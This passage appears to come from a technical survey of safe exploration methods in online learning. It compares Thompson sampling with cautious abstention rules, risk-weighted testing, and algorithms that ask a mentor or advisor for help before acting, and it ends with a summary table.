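The first two assumptions imply that r(x) is above −L‖x‖. The learner therefore knows how bad committing could be, on average, before it commits.

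Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret when r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. The proof extends to algorithms that commit with a fixed positive probability regardless of the input.

Thompson sampling can be one of these algorithms. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to r(x) = 1 and r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. In the first round, it has a one-half probability of drawing r(x) = 1 and committing, however far the input is from the origin. If the inputs come from a Cauchy distribution, its Bayesian regret is infinite even though the prior is correct. The Bayesian bounds described earlier don't apply because they require the means to have a limited range.

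Caution cannot help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin. Committing once gives regret LT − 1 if r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and never committing over T rounds gives regret T if r(x) = 1. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both cases.

For less extreme inputs, Liaw and Plaut give a rule with three cases.

1. If x is further than about ln T from the origin, abstain.
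2. Otherwise, find the small cube that contains x. If the cube's average reward is below zero even after adding a margin for noise and another for differences within the cube, abstain.
3. In all other cases, commit and update the cube's average.

Within the trusted region the rule is optimistic, like UCB, and allows expected losses of up to about L ln T in a round, or about 14L when T is one million. The caution comes from the radius, so a Thompson sampler could replace the second test with a posterior draw for each cube and keep the same radius, but Liaw and Plaut do not analyse such a version.

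With cubes of side T^(−1/(d+2)), the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (ln T)^(d+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The second term accounts for the reward forgone by abstaining on distant inputs, where committing might have earned up to 1. For a standard Cauchy distribution and a million rounds, about 4.6% of inputs are outside the trusted region, so the reward forgone is at most about 46,000. The first term is less useful in practice, because a learner that always abstains has regret of at most T. Even with d = 1 and every constant set to 1, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds.

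Liaw and Plaut compared their algorithm with a standard UCB algorithm that divides the inputs into bins, but did not test Thompson sampling. They simulated one-dimensional inputs over up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs for each algorithm. When r(x) = 1, both algorithms did well. When r(x) = 1 − |x|, UCB still did well on Gaussian inputs, because distant inputs were rare, but had extremely high regret on Cauchy inputs. Their algorithm had low regret on both kinds of input.

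The method protects against losses from unfamiliar situations but not against rare losses in familiar ones. If committing loses 1,000 with probability 0.001 at every input, that loss counts as noise in the model. The algorithm takes L and σ as inputs, so the designer still needs to know the scale of the loss. In this example, σ would have to be about 269, and T would have to reach about 10^25 rounds before the first term fell below it.

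### Testing where catastrophes are likely

Sometimes a learner can test actions in a simulator, or have people judge them, so a catastrophe during testing does no harm. The problem is then how many tests the learner needs.

Suppose the learner tests K policies and then deploys one. Situations x come from a known distribution p. A policy earns a reward R(x) between 0 and b, and causes a catastrophe with probability C(x), for which the penalty is 1/τ. Its payoff is R(x) − C(x)/τ. A standard algorithm called Median Elimination finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of tests of order

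K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The designer may be able to guess which situations are dangerous. Let q be the true distribution of situations in which a given policy causes a catastrophe, and let q̂ be the designer's guess. Assume that q̂ gives every situation at least 1/a of its probability under q. The learner draws one situation x from p to measure the reward and another, x′, from q̂ to measure the risk. The score for the test is

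R(x) − min(a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′)/(q̂(x′)τ)).

The ratio p/q̂ corrects for testing dangerous situations more often than they occur. The cap keeps a single test from dominating the average. It does no harm as long as at least one policy carries no risk, because any policy dangerous enough to reach the cap scores at least ε below the risk-free one. The number of tests is now of order

K (b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

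which does not depend on the penalty. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and a penalty of 1,000, the squared factor falls from about 1,000,000 to 144, so the learner needs about 7,000 times fewer tests.

This comparison makes the guess look more valuable than it is, because Median Elimination is an inefficient way to look for rare catastrophes. Without the guess, checking each policy for a clean record takes about 6,000 tests at a tolerated loss of 0.5, and this number grows in proportion to the penalty rather than to its square. Suppose each situation either always or never causes a catastrophe for a given policy. If a policy has any catastrophic situations, at least a tenth of the draws from q̂ reveal one, so 29 clean tests give 95% confidence that it has none. The guess therefore reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 200.

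If the guess leaves out one kind of catastrophe, no finite a satisfies the assumption, and the learner can run any number of tests without detecting that catastrophe. The designer no longer needs to know how large the loss is, but does need to know which kinds of catastrophe the guess must include.

A related method works without a separate testing phase. In each round the learner picks a policy and either tests it, which earns nothing, or deploys it without seeing the result. The learner needs estimates of how often each choice requires testing, which may be too high by a constant factor in total but never too low. If one policy is always safe, capping the penalty keeps both the regret and the number of tests to order T^(5/6), however large the original penalty. The underlying algorithm, Exp3, handles rewards chosen by an adversary and does not use a posterior. Thompson sampling has no separate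 tests, so the learner takes the loss whenever it discovers a catastrophe.

### Asking a mentor

If no simulator exists, a person may still know which actions are safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. The learner never observes the probabilities, only the mentor's answers.

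A mentor alone isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. In one counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the safe action can differ between many small sections of that range. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of only 1 in 40,000. After the learner asks the mentor 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections are still unexplored, and in those it guesses wrong half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

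The problem is solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for standard online learning. Plaut and colleagues also assume that copying the mentor's action from a nearby input raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Their algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight. It asks for help at random times, and whenever the mentor has not recommended the drawn policy's action at any sufficiently similar input.

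With one-dimensional inputs, regret shrinks like T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows like T^(5/6), up to logarithms and constants. When T is a million rounds, the learner asks a question at random in a tenth of them. The weighted draw resembles Thompson sampling, but the weights are not posterior probabilities under a model of the rewards. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it is often too hard to compute.

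*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions can permanently change the learner's situation. The learner must now earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many possible states.

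### Asking for help with posterior sampling

Kosoy's algorithm combines true posterior sampling with asking an advisor for help. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

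The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. In Kosoy's two-environment example, ordinary posterior sampling with equal prior probabilities takes the fatal action half the time. With an advisor, the learner delegates the first choice, sees which action the advisor takes and rules out the wrong environment. The learner is protected by the check before each action rather than by the random draw of an environment.

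For an effective horizon of h rounds, regret grows like h^(3/4) and the number of delegated actions like h^(1/4). With a million rounds, these factors are about 32,000 and 32. But the regret bound for each fixed hypothesis also grows like the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses and the unspecified constant set to 1, this bound is informative only for horizons beyond 10^12 rounds.

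Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use posterior sampling only to decide when the agent should defer to a mentor. The agent collects the most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of its posterior, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It also samples one world model and one model of the mentor. It defers if following the sampled mentor in the sampled world has a value that exceeds its own policy's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

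Their safety proof starts from the fact that past data cannot rule out a disaster that has never happened. For any event that has not yet occurred, we can construct a model that matches the true world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Data collected before the event cannot change the relative probability of this model and the true one, because both make the same predictions until then. Thompson sampling acts on the disaster model only in rounds when it draws that model, while the pessimistic agent takes it into account in every round if β is high enough.

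The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the disaster model. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result, and the agent generally cannot be computed in practice.

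| Method | Needs in advance | Avoids an action when | Gives up | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Prior and reward model | Another action has a higher draw | Protection from losses its model misses | Yes |
| Liaw and Plaut | L, σ and a familiar region | The input is too distant or data show harm | Gains in unfamiliar situations | No |
| Tests guided by a guess | Where catastrophes occur | Tests show too much risk | Time for testing | No |
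| Plaut and colleagues | A class containing the mentor's policy | No similar answer supports it | The mentor's time | No |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses | The advisor might never take it | The advisor's time | Yes |
| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the true world | Its worst case is poor | Practical computation | Only for asking |

Kosoy assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as do Cohen and Hutter. In their models, the most an agent can lose through a fatal mistake is all future reward, so their results cover irreversible errors but not single losses of unlimited size.
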